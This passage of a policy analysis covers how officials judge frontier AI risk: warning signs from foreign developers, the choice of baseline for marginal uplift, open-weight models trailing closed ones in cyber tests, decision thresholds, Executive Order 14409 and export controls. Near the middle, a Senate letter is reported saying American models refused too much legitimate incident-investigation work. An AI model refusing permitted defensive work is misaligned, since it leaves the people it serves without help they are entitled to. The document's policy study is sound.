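American officials can't ask a Chinese developer for early access to its next model, so they have to infer its abilities from outside. Rosen and Covino want the Director of National Intelligence to set up a dedicated team to track foreign computing infrastructure, research, the movement of skilled workers and government doctrine on AI. The director would work with CAISI and the National Cyber Director to choose which warning signs to watch for.

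A sign is useful only if it appears more often before a threshold is crossed than at other times. Suppose analysts see a 20% chance that a foreign developer will cross a threshold within six months. They then discover a large new computing cluster, which they would expect to see before 60% of crossings but also in 20% of the periods when no crossing follows. Their estimate should rise to 43%:

> (0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 0.43

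A second, independent sign of the same strength would raise the estimate to 69%. A report that the developer had bought electricity for the same cluster would add very little, because it is mostly the same evidence.

Analysts don't yet have enough past cases of AI crossing a threshold to know these percentages. Indicators based on computing power could also miss a developer that trains its model on the outputs of a stronger American model. Meserole warns that this method, known as distillation, can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards.

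The lead time is also short. Rosen and Covino put China's AI industry seven to eight months behind the American frontier, and UK AISI estimates from its cyber tests that the best open-weight models are four to seven months behind the leading closed ones. If analysts need three months to confirm a warning and officials need two more to act, an eight-month gap leaves three months to spare, but a four-month gap is a month too short. Officials may do better to start preparing when an American model crosses the threshold than to wait for intelligence from abroad.

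Analysts can check warnings about foreign models sooner than forecasts of epidemics, often within months. When a Chinese company releases its model, CAISI and UK AISI can test it, as they did with Kimi K3, and analysts can compare the results with their predictions.

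## Choosing the baseline: compared with what?

Suppose 5% of beginners complete a dangerous task with internet search, 15% with an open-weight model that anyone can already download, and 18% with a new model. The success rate with the new model is 13 percentage points higher than with internet search, but only 3 points higher than with the open-weight model. If officials had agreed to restrict any model that adds at least 10 points, they would restrict the new model if the baseline were internet search, but not if it were the open-weight model.

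Neither figure is quite right, because some attackers would have used the open-weight model and others would not. If a share u of them would have used it, and all of them would use the new model, the uplift in percentage points is:

> 18 − [15u + 5(1 − u)] = 13 − 10u

The new model crosses the threshold if at most 30% of attackers would have used the open-weight model. No public study appears to have measured that share, so officials who pick one of the two baselines are assuming the share is either zero or 100%.

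Industry policies often leave the baseline open. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compares a model with "other baseline resources", which could mean almost anything. The Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes several members' baselines. Microsoft's baseline includes the open-weight models currently available, so by its wording the new model adds 3 points. Amazon's includes public research and "existing tools", which may or may not include other companies' models. The new model adds close to 13 points over OpenAI's 2021 baseline for biological weapons.

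### How small steps add up

Now suppose officials accept any release that adds less than 5 points to what people can already do. Companies then release five open-weight models, one after another:

| Release | Success rate | Gain over the previous best tool | Gain over internet search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | – | – |
| First | 8% | 3 points | 3 points |
| Second | 11% | 3 points | 6 points |
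| Third | 14% | 3 points | 9 points |
| Fourth | 17% | 3 points | 12 points |
| Fifth | 20% | 3 points | 15 points |

The success rate has quadrupled without any release breaking the limit. A single release that added 15 points would have broken it, so the rule also favours companies that improve their models in small, frequent steps. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep", and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls it the "boiling frog".

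Small steps are also very hard to measure. Detecting the rise from 17% to 20% would take about 2,600 people per group, by the sample-size formula used earlier for the novice trials, compared with about 70 for the whole rise from 5% to 20%. A laboratory trial of realistic size could therefore detect the increase in risk from all five models together, but not the increase from the fifth alone.

### Marginal risk or total risk

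The case for judging marginal risk came out of the debate over open-weight models. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that critics had shown such models could give out dangerous information, but not that the models added to what was already on the internet. If they add nothing, restricting them protects nobody and takes away a useful tool. Anthropic made this kind of argument about Fable 5 in June 2026, and American export law has a similar test, called foreign availability.

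Kapoor and colleagues proposed that any analysis should name the threat, estimate existing risk and defences, look for evidence that open models add to the risk, consider how easily defenders could respond, and state its assumptions. They checked seven earlier studies against these six steps and found that six of the studies had left out some steps. Because of these omissions, those studies could not establish an increase in risk by themselves, though the omissions did not make them wrong.

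This approach doesn't always favour release. Kapoor and colleagues found a considerable marginal risk from open image models, which people were already using to make sexual images of real people without their consent. They judged the marginal risk to be low for automated searches for software flaws, but that was in February 2024, and they assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. The cyber results of 2026 are a good reason to redo the analysis.

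People who prefer to judge total risk point out that society bears all of it, whichever company adds the last part. Suppose two companies release equally capable open-weight models, and either model alone raises beginners' success rate from 5% to 15%. Each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would leave the rate at 15%. Without either model the rate would still be 5%, so the two companies are together responsible for a 10-point increase that neither has to account for.

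Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, compare this to the case of a worker who became ill after working at five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have become ill anyway, but some courts would hold all of them liable. They also doubt that an airline could persuade a regulator to relax safety rules by pointing out that a competitor had killed more passengers.

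Other industries use marginal comparisons. European transport regulators, for example, apply the principle that a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. A new train usually replaces an old one, so the total risk stays the same or falls. But earlier open-weight models remain available after a new one is released, so attackers can choose whichever suits them or use several together.

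One remedy for drift is to fix the baseline at a date. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* compares a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" one that includes the riskiest models already available. It warns that moving to a post-AI baseline could make every model look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* shows a practical advantage of a fixed date. It starts from a world without language models, so researchers can base much of the estimate on recorded attacks.

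The strongest objection to a fixed baseline is that it becomes less useful over time for deciding what to do about a particular model. By 2026, a model weaker than several free ones could still show a large gain over the tools of 2021, but restricting it would achieve little. Changes unrelated to AI, such as cheaper laboratory equipment, can also make the baseline outdated.

A limit on the total gain would stop the drift, but it may be unfair. If officials allowed a total gain of 10 points over internet search, the fourth model in the table would break the limit. Its developer would bear the whole burden for adding only 3 points, although other companies had added the first 9.

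Both figures are useful to officials. The gain over existing tools is the better guide when deciding whether to restrict a particular model, and the gain since a fixed date when deciding whether society needs other protection, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA or replacing vulnerable software. If a company publishes only the gain over existing tools, which is the smaller figure, officials lack the evidence to decide on those other protections.

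### When a rival has weaker safeguards

Some developers use a fixed baseline date to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold, but let competitors' behaviour affect which safeguards they then apply. When OpenAI updated its framework in April 2025, it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that this had happened, announce the change, judge that the change did not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the rule at the time. The rewrite that Constantin reported may change the rule.

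The last condition is weak. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 90% of attackers and the rival's stopped 50%, OpenAI could drop to 51% and still have the stronger safeguards. The main limit on how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards is therefore the condition on overall risk, which has no numerical threshold.

Relaxing safeguards would increase the risk of misuse unless attackers knew about the rival's model, could switch to it easily, and gained nothing from using both models. Williams and colleagues consider the first two assumptions questionable and the third unlikely. A famous product with weak safeguards could attract people who had never heard of the rival's model. A company would also have to judge a competitor's model and safeguards from outside, when it has trouble assessing its own. It would also have a financial reason to conclude that relaxing its safeguards adds no risk.

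The argument is stronger for protection against theft, because nobody needs to steal a model if they can download an equally good one. Google's September 2025 framework allowed weaker security for a model if it was not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security.

Companies could go further and include models they expect rivals to release in the baseline. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that each company might then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. A company could use a forecast of a rival's release to help justify its own, which could then prompt the rival to go ahead.

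Anthropic has moved away from promises that bind it regardless of what its competitors do. According to GovAI, its first policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place. In the current version, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

In exchange, Anthropic accepts extra duties when it relies on this argument. If it concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high total risk, and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that its own share of that risk is small, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and explain how the comparison affected its decision. If the argument plays a major role, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. These rules would make the reasoning easier to challenge, but they take effect only if Anthropic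 itself concludes that the total risk is high.

Anthropic also promises to delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong case for safety, provided there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that this commits the company to safety only when it is in the lead. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it does not commit to doing so.

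### How far open-weight models trail

The value of restricting a closed model depends on how soon attackers can download an equivalent open-weight model. In July 2026, UK AISI estimated this delay for cyber capabilities by matching each open-weight model to the closed model with the most similar results, then counting the months between their releases.

The main comparison used 70 of the institute's 96 short hacking tasks, chosen because they allowed comparisons with older models. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well at all four difficulty levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

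AISI also ran each model ten times on The Last Ones, the simulated company network described earlier. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. The institute's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag comes from the two GLM-5.2 results together. Through most of 2025, the lag was six to ten months. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leader in hacking even when it came out. The estimate therefore applies only to the best open-weight model.

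AISI probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, so the true lag may be shorter. Only eight of the 70 short tasks are at expert level, but a test of all 96 with 50 million tokens per task matched the same pairs of models. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has few networks to test on. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

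A larger uncertainty is whether open-weight models will make the same big jump in ability that closed models made with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The open-weight models had caught up only with closed models released by February, and AISI says its result doesn't predict whether they will make that jump. Kimi K3, released soon afterwards, averaged slightly more steps on The Last Ones than Opus 4.6, which was five months older, so it had not yet matched Mythos Preview either. The estimate also covers only cyber, and the lag in biology could be quite different.

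Price affects the counterfactual as well. A run of 100 million tokens on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For $1,000, an attacker could make about 12 attempts with Opus or 840 with DeepSeek. If Opus succeeded 40% of the time and DeepSeek only 1% (both invented figures), the attacker would still get about eight successes with DeepSeek and five with Opus. The price difference matters most for criminals who can try many victims, and much less for a spy who has one target and must not be noticed.

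### What a lag of some months is worth

Suppose an unrestricted closed model would cause ten extra successful attacks a month, and restricting it prevents eight of them. Once an equally capable open-weight model is released, the restriction prevents very little. If that release comes after seven months, the restriction has prevented 56 attacks. If it comes after four months, the restriction has prevented 32. If officials also spend the first two of those four months deciding, while the model is on sale, the total falls to 16.

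The benefit can last longer if defenders use the time to fix vulnerable systems. If they fix 10% of the remaining ones each month, they will have fixed 34% after four months and 52% after seven, leaving fewer easy targets for attackers with the open-weight model. AISI likewise describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare. A restriction that also locked out defenders would waste much of that time.

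Restricting each new model in turn can also keep most attackers behind. If the length of tasks the best models can complete doubles every four months, attackers using open-weight models that lag the best closed models by four months can manage tasks only half as long. With a seven-month lag, they can manage tasks about 30% as long. But open-weight models keep improving too, so the danger can grow even if the lag stays the same.

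Jack Clark notes in *Import AI 465* that most ideas about AI policy assume a small number of companies whose products a government can influence. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models and so has an interest in this debate, but the point follows from AISI's measurements. As the lag shrinks, controls on those companies protect society for less time, and more protection has to come from defences that work whichever model an attacker uses.

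*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes basing the precautions for an open-weight release on how far the model trails the best closed models, with only light precautions for those far behind. That is reasonable when the best closed models are not very dangerous. Once the best closed models can attack well-defended networks, a model well behind them could still do serious harm, so the gap alone is a poor measure of risk. The framework also recommends deciding in advance what would trigger a new evaluation, because users can modify the model after its release.

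A judgment based on marginal risk can also be out of date before publication. In cyber, a publication delay of almost six months, like Active Site's, would be long enough for open-weight models to match some of the closed models that were leading when the trial finished.

### Control groups, safeguards and users

Search engines now include AI summaries, so an "internet only" control group gets some AI help unless the summaries are blocked. Active Site blocked them, which makes its control group a better guide to how novices would do without AI than to how they would really work. Leaving the summaries on would have made the comparison more realistic but would have hidden some of AI's total effect. A trial could measure both the total effect and the new model's advantage over existing tools by using three groups: one with AI blocked, one with the best free tools and one with the new model.

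People in the group without AI may also use it secretly. If a share c of them do, and perform as well as the group with AI, the trial will understate the effect:

> measured gap = true gap × (1 − c)

Blocking AI on laboratory computers can't stop people in the control group from asking a chatbot at home, which can make AI's benefit look smaller than it is. Few people in the control group of Active Site's trial admitted to using AI. Even if it had helped them as much as it helped the group allowed to use it, a true gap of 10 points between the groups would have shrunk only to about 9.5. If 30% of the control group had cheated, the gap would have shrunk to 7 points, and the trial would have needed about twice as many people to detect it.

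Learning is harder to prevent. If participants alternate between working with and without AI, as some did in the study by Zhang and colleagues, what they learn from a model on one problem may help them solve a later one without it, which would make AI look less useful. Years of using chatbots may also have made people better at planning and searching on their own.

Testers could avoid this by reusing an old control group. METR says the Active Site trial helped settle a major disagreement about how well novices do without AI. But the internet group had only five successes, so the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from roughly 3% to 15%. A later trial might also have better teaching materials or more motivated volunteers, and officials could mistake the resulting improvement for uplift from AI.

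**Safeguards on or off.** With safeguards on, the result depends on what blocked users do next. In the example at the start of this section, suppose safeguards on the new model stop nine users in ten, who then turn to the next best tool. If they turn to internet search, the average success rate across all users is 6.3%, which is 11.7 points below the 18% rate without safeguards. If they turn to the open-weight model, the average is 15.3%, only 2.7 points below. The same safeguards can therefore prevent much less when blocked users have a better alternative.

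Unskilled users, by contrast, make the gain look smaller than it is. If volunteers get only half the benefit that a practised user would, a true gain of 13 points over internet search will look like 6.5, below the 10-point threshold. METR suspects that trials may understate what models can do outside the laboratory, partly because participants are slow to learn how to use them and partly because other companies may take months to build helpful tools around a new model. Giving the volunteers more training would reduce the problem, but the group using the older model would need the same training. Otherwise, the trial would also measure the effect of the training.

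### Counting defenders' gains

A model that helps criminals find software flaws can also help the people who fix them. Kapoor and colleagues therefore include defenders' responses when assessing marginal risk. They argue that AI could favour defence in cyber, because defenders have better access to their own systems and can monitor them at machine speed. OpenAI describes the danger at its High cyber threshold as one that could upset the balance between attackers and defenders.

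When officials estimate the net harm of releasing a model to everyone, they should subtract only the defensive benefits that would be lost by restricting access. Suppose a public release would lead to 30 more successful attacks a year but help defenders prevent 40. Compared with no release, that means ten fewer attacks. But the developer could instead give the model only to vetted defenders. If they could prevent 32 of the 40, then opening it to everyone would prevent eight more attacks and cause 30.

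Timing and who is attacked also matter. An attacker can use a new flaw on the day a model finds it, while a hospital may need months to test and install the fix. The delay could be even longer in biology, because a vaccine has to go through trials and manufacture before it protects anyone. The same model might also help a large bank more than it harms it, but only harm a small clinic with no security staff.

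Subtracting gains from losses works best when both involve the same kind of harm. Prevented break-ins can reasonably offset some additional ones, but a faster search for cancer drugs, however valuable, does not reduce the risk of an epidemic. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework has no way to weigh such benefits against the marginal risk, and so cannot by itself determine whether a model should be released.

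## From test results to a deployment decision

Test results rarely prove that a model has crossed a threshold, so developers and officials usually have to act on a probability. Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss L that otherwise occurs with probability p. Without the precaution, the expected loss is p × L, so the precaution is worth taking when:

> p > C ÷ L

If a delay costs $100 million and would prevent $5 billion in damage, a 2% chance of that damage is enough to justify the delay, because the cost is one-fiftieth of the damage. An official who delayed deployment only if the damage was more likely than not would be using a cut-off 25 times too high.

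### Acting without proof

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against theft and biological misuse. It could no longer rule out that the model was over its weapons threshold, though it had not concluded that it was. Similarly, in July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology without definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm. Neither company published figures for C or L. The rule explains why such decisions can be sensible, but it is not evidence that the companies reasoned this way.

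Both companies released their products with extra safeguards instead of withholding them. The rule can explain that too, because each further precaution has to justify its own cost. Here is an invented example in which a model over the threshold would cause $5 billion in damage if the developer did nothing:

| Precaution | Total cost | Damage prevented | Worth adding if the chance exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
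| Filters on dangerous topics | $50 million | $3 billion | 1.7% |
| Filters and a limited release | $200 million | $4 billion | 15% |
| No release at all | $1 billion | $5 billion | 80% |

Limiting the release costs another $150 million and would prevent another $1 billion in damage, so it is worth the cost only if the chance of that damage is at least 15%. A developer that put the chance at 5% would add the filters but not limit the release.

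One objection to "cannot rule out" verdicts is that no evidence of safety could be enough to avoid one. Testers can always imagine a better prompt or a more skilled user, so every new model would end up restricted and the tests would be pointless.

The reply is that the developer doesn't need certainty, only a probability below C ÷ L. Suppose testers start with a 20% chance that a model is over the threshold. Their test wrongly clears 10% of dangerous models and correctly clears 90% of safe ones. If it clears this model, the chance falls to 2.7%:

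> (0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.027

A second, independent test with the same result would lower it to 0.3%, under the 2% cut-off. Anthropic has also cleared models in practice. It released the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 under its ordinary protections on the same day as Opus 4.

But tests are never fully independent. If there is a 1% chance that all of them share a flaw that hides a dangerous model's ability, such as weak elicitation, the probability that the model is dangerous cannot fall below about 0.25%, however many tests it passes. That is low enough to skip a precaution when the ratio of its cost to the harm is 1 to 50. For a $100 million precaution against a $1 trillion epidemic, the cut-off is 0.01%, which is too low for these tests to establish. The objection is right about cheap precautions against the worst disasters, which developers should probably take whatever the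 tests show. Evidence of safety can still settle whether to take expensive precautions.

The probability that justifies acting also depends on who decides. If society should act at a 2% chance of harm, a company that would bear only a tenth of the damage would wait for a 20% chance. Officials are biased toward acting too early, since the public may blame them for an attack but seldom for a delayed product. They can also overlook how restrictions hinder defenders. In a U.S. Senate letter dated August 3, 2026, five senators wrote that the company that OpenAI's models broke into in July had to use a Chinese model to investigate, because American models refused too much of the work.

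### Executive Order 14409

Since June 2026, the US government has had a written procedure for taking part in these decisions. Roll Call (2026) reported that the administration considered mandatory reviews of new models but dropped the idea, and quoted President Trump as unwilling to do anything that would get in the way of America's lead over China. Section 3 of the order he signed on June 2 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up a voluntary system.

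Clause 3(a) requires the three agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to use it to set the threshold for a covered frontier model. They share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The clause covers only cyber, so a model that could guide a novice through making a biological virus would not qualify unless it was also good at hacking.

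Clause 3(a) of the White House order assigns "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, who consults the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. Read literally, the phrase refers to setting the threshold, the only determination the clause has mentioned up to that point. The Federation of American Scientists reads it as also covering the decision on whether each model has crossed the threshold. That reading is more practical, since the order doesn't assign that decision to anyone else.

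Under clause 3(b) of the order, developers can ask the government whether a model they are still building would be covered. If it would, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The order doesn't limit how long the partners can have the model to themselves, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days. It also has no rule for what happens if the government dislikes what it finds.

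Clause 3(c) bars anyone from reading the section as authorising a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security, a legal publication, argues that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement anyway without relying on an existing statute or getting a new one from Congress. But the bar applies only to this section of the order, so it did not stop the Commerce Department from using export law against Anthropic ten days later.

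Section 2 of the order also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain defensive tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". For those organisations to benefit, officials need to know how well a model finds and fixes flaws, as well as how well it attacks.

### The unpublished framework

A White House official said on August 3 that the framework was complete, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials went through it with companies the next day. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among those present. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement.

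Most of what outsiders know about the text comes from people briefed at that meeting. They told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that a covered model is a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but that the framework doesn't clearly define either term. "National security risks" could extend beyond cyber, although the order provides only for cyber benchmarks. During the 30 days, the model must stay in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees can use it and detailed logs of who does. Officials from several parts of the administration review the model.

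Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the finished product. Results can differ noticeably between versions, as UK AISI's did for two versions of Mythos Preview, so testing a near-final model makes the verdict more likely to apply to what customers will get. But it also leaves less time to fix a problem before the planned launch.

The order refers to AI models without singling out open-weight ones. The framework excludes them, stating that nothing in it restricts open models once their developers have released them. This looks backwards under the decision rule. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after release, so a mistake about one does more harm, and a lower probability of danger should be enough to justify a month of testing.

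The framework's exclusion of open-weight models matters less for Chinese models, because a voluntary arrangement would not bind their developers anyway. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". That does not explain why it leaves out American open-weight models, whose developers could cooperate. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reports that officials told companies they were considering adding open-weight models.

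The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. Asked why the public could not see the framework, the White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". It was still unpublished on September 10, when CBS News asked about it, and on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed questions that no outsider could answer. It appears not to have been published since. More than two dozen advocates from the left and right have asked for the details, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

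### What CAISI still publishes

Executive Order 14409 does not mention CAISI and gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role, through the director of NIST. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that shortly after CAISI posted an announcement of new testing agreements, while the White House was still working on the order, it was told to take the announcement down.

A week after Trump signed the order, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. In a letter that followed on June 26, Senator Budd, a Republican, praised the NSA's expertise in cybersecurity but asked the White House to let CAISI work alongside it and publish its research "to the extent possible" (U.S. Senate, 2026). He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models had helped businesses avoid unsafe products.

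NIST lists several CAISI publications since then, including assessments of GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, a guide to preparing for incidents during training and testing, and a draft guide to measuring uplift, which is open for comment until February 22, 2027. The November news report that the center had stopped publishing its research was therefore too sweeping, or is now out of date.

All three models are Chinese. In the Kimi K3 assessment, UK AISI and CAISI refer to the American models only by phrases such as "the most cyber-capable U.S. models", so readers can't tell which of them completed the simulated network attack in seven of ten attempts. In 2024, CAISI's predecessor and its British counterpart jointly published results from testing American models before release. The change is consistent with an instruction to keep quiet about American models in particular, but the instruction itself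 is not public.

UK AISI still names American models in its own reports, which makes it the best public check on the US government's verdicts. Conner asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, UK AISI could lose the early access that lets it publish results close to a model's launch.

### Staged release

When officials or developers are worried about a model, the developer usually releases it in stages, starting with a few vetted organisations. Anthropic did this on its own initiative in April 2026, giving Mythos Preview to selected defenders and withholding it from the public.

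On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. OpenAI also said such a process should not become "the long-term default", according to the risk consultancy RANE (2026). The administration cleared a broad launch by July 8, and the model came out the next day.

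The limited stage lasted 13 days and ended more than three weeks before the framework was complete. Nobody has published what the government tested then, or what result would have held GPT-5.6 back, so it is impossible to tell whether the delay did any good. A delay for testing is worthwhile only if some possible result would change the decision. If officials would have cleared the model whatever they found, the only benefit was that the partners got access 13 days early.

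A longer list of partners spreads that benefit more widely but makes a leak more likely. Suppose each partner has a 0.5% chance per month of letting an outsider use its access. With 10 partners, the chance of at least one such failure in a month is about 5%. With 50, it is about 22%:

> 1 − 0.995^50 ≈ 0.22

The figures are invented, but they show why a developer might refuse model access to a small hospital with weak security, even though such a hospital badly needs help finding its security flaws. A specialist firm could instead use the model on the hospital's behalf.

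Google has taken a milder approach. Forlini reports that the company let the government use its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, but does not mention any delay at the government's request.

### Is the system really voluntary?

In the Center for American Progress article, Conner calls the arrangement "voluntary in name only". The Democratic-leaning think tank points out that OpenAI agreed to the limited launch two weeks after the Commerce Department's export order forced Anthropic to take two models off the market.

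Under the decision rule, an unstated threat can be enough to make a developer accept a delay. Suppose a month's delay costs a developer $100 million and a forced shutdown would cost $2 billion. The developer should accept the delay if it thinks refusing would raise the chance of a shutdown by more than 5 percentage points. After June 2026, a cautious board could easily have believed the risk was that high. The law firm Ropes & Gray had warned when the order came out that voluntary schemes with many participants tend to become expected practice.

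Even so, a developer's decision to take part does not prove coercion. Companies also benefit from working with the NSA, which may know of foreign attacks they have missed, and several were sharing models with the government before the order. What happens to a company that refuses will show whether participation is voluntary, but no such case has become public under the framework. The Congressional Research Service, by contrast, sees a risk of gaps in the system if major developers decline to take part.

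Conner worries more about abuse. In the article's hypothetical example, an administration secretly makes one party's national committee, but not the other's, a trusted partner before an election. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but with no published criteria for partners, outsiders would struggle to detect it.

### Speed and secrecy

The administration has a reasonable case for moving fast. Ropes & Gray notes that the criteria will not go through the public comment process that federal standards usually do. If that process took a year, and the length of tasks that models can complete doubled every four months, models could handle tasks eight times as long by the time the rule took effect. Even with a 60-day deadline, the framework came too late for Mythos Preview, which had gone to its first users in April.

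The need to move quickly is a good reason to skip a long consultation at the start, but not to keep the framework secret afterwards. Officials could publish it and revise it every few months.

Secrecy is easiest to justify for the benchmark tasks and the pass mark. An attacker would probably learn little from the criteria for trusted partners, the review timetable, or the appeal process. The August Senate letter asked for much of this, including notice to the company, a chance to submit technical evidence, and a route to reconsideration. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Forlini, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

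Tech Policy Press suggests a compromise in which officials keep the red-team benchmarks classified but publish a screen, based on computing power or capability, so developers know whether they face a review. Training compute is a weak proxy for hacking ability, so a compute screen would send some harmless models to review and might miss some dangerous ones. Reviewing a harmless model does little damage if the review is short. To miss fewer dangerous models, officials could keep the power to request any model, including those the screen cleared.

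Giving the job to the NSA also has drawbacks that better disclosure would not remove. The agency knows more about offensive hacking than any civilian office, which is a strong reason to involve it. But it breaks into foreign networks, so it could gain from having a powerful model before its targets have fixed their systems. It might never delay a release for this reason, but outsiders could not tell if it did. Ropes & Gray adds that foreign developers may hesitate to hand their models to an American signals intelligence agency. The Congressional Research Service warns that storing sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers.

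Limiting the order to cyber was defensible as a first step, because thirty days is enough for many hacking tests but too short for a laboratory trial. But the most severe losses may come from biology, where the cut-off for acting is lowest and the order provides no benchmark. CAISI can still test for biological risks under its own agreements, though the results don't lead to a designation.

### Independent assessors

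The Federation of American Scientists wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centres to assess models alongside the agencies. It names MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, a computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. All four have secure facilities and have worked with the agencies that run the benchmarks. They would give their findings to federal officials, who would still make the decision, much as they do in FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services.

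A second assessor could catch many of the dangerous models the NSA missed. If the NSA wrongly cleared 10% of dangerous models and an independent assessor wrongly cleared 20%, only 2% would get past both. But false alarms would become more common if either could trigger a designation. If the NSA wrongly flagged 5% of safe models and the assessor 10%, together they would flag about 14.5%. The benefit of a second assessor would shrink if it used the NSA's own benchmark, because a weakness in the benchmark would lead both to make the same mistakes.

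These centres are independent of the developers but not of the government. They depend on federal contracts, many from the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. A centre might hesitate to tell an important customer that its threshold was wrong. Publishing how often the assessors and the NSA disagreed, without naming the models, would help outsiders judge whether the check was working.

The Federation proposes that NIST consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria for partners based on what each organisation does. A water company could then see whether it qualified, and a rejected applicant could point to the rule it had met. Publishing the criteria would cost little and reveal nothing about the benchmark, so officials could do it before settling the harder question of who assesses the models.

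Congress could go further than either proposal. OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework in the same week as the order, as described by Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. A bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, would require security testing and independent audits, according to Tech Policy Press. The Center for American Progress would give the executive branch a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure and court review. Under such a law, a company could challenge a verdict. The current order rules that out because section 5 creates no right enforceable against the government.

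## From test results to export controls

Executive Order 14409 relies on companies to cooperate, but export law lets the Commerce Department compel them, with criminal penalties for those that disobey. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can require a licence before a company sends an item abroad or releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. The law treats such a release as a "deemed export" to that person's home country.

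The department has tried two very different ways of controlling AI models. In January 2025 it issued a general rule based on training compute, and in June 2026 it sent one company a letter about two models.

### Counting training operations

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The bureau cited intelligence assessments that AI could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction and could support powerful cyber operations. It controlled the weights because rivals could often find the rest of a model's design in published work or reconstruct it.

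The rule did not cover open-weight models, and it exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight one. If a new open-weight model overtook five closed models, all five would become exempt, because foreign users could already download something better. BIS had in effect written a marginal-risk test into the rule, with a baseline that would rise as open-weight models improved.

Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, but the text stayed in the federal regulations, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally removed it 18 months later in a rule about chips, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which notes that the government had never enforced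 the old rule. BIS also removed the control-list category for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

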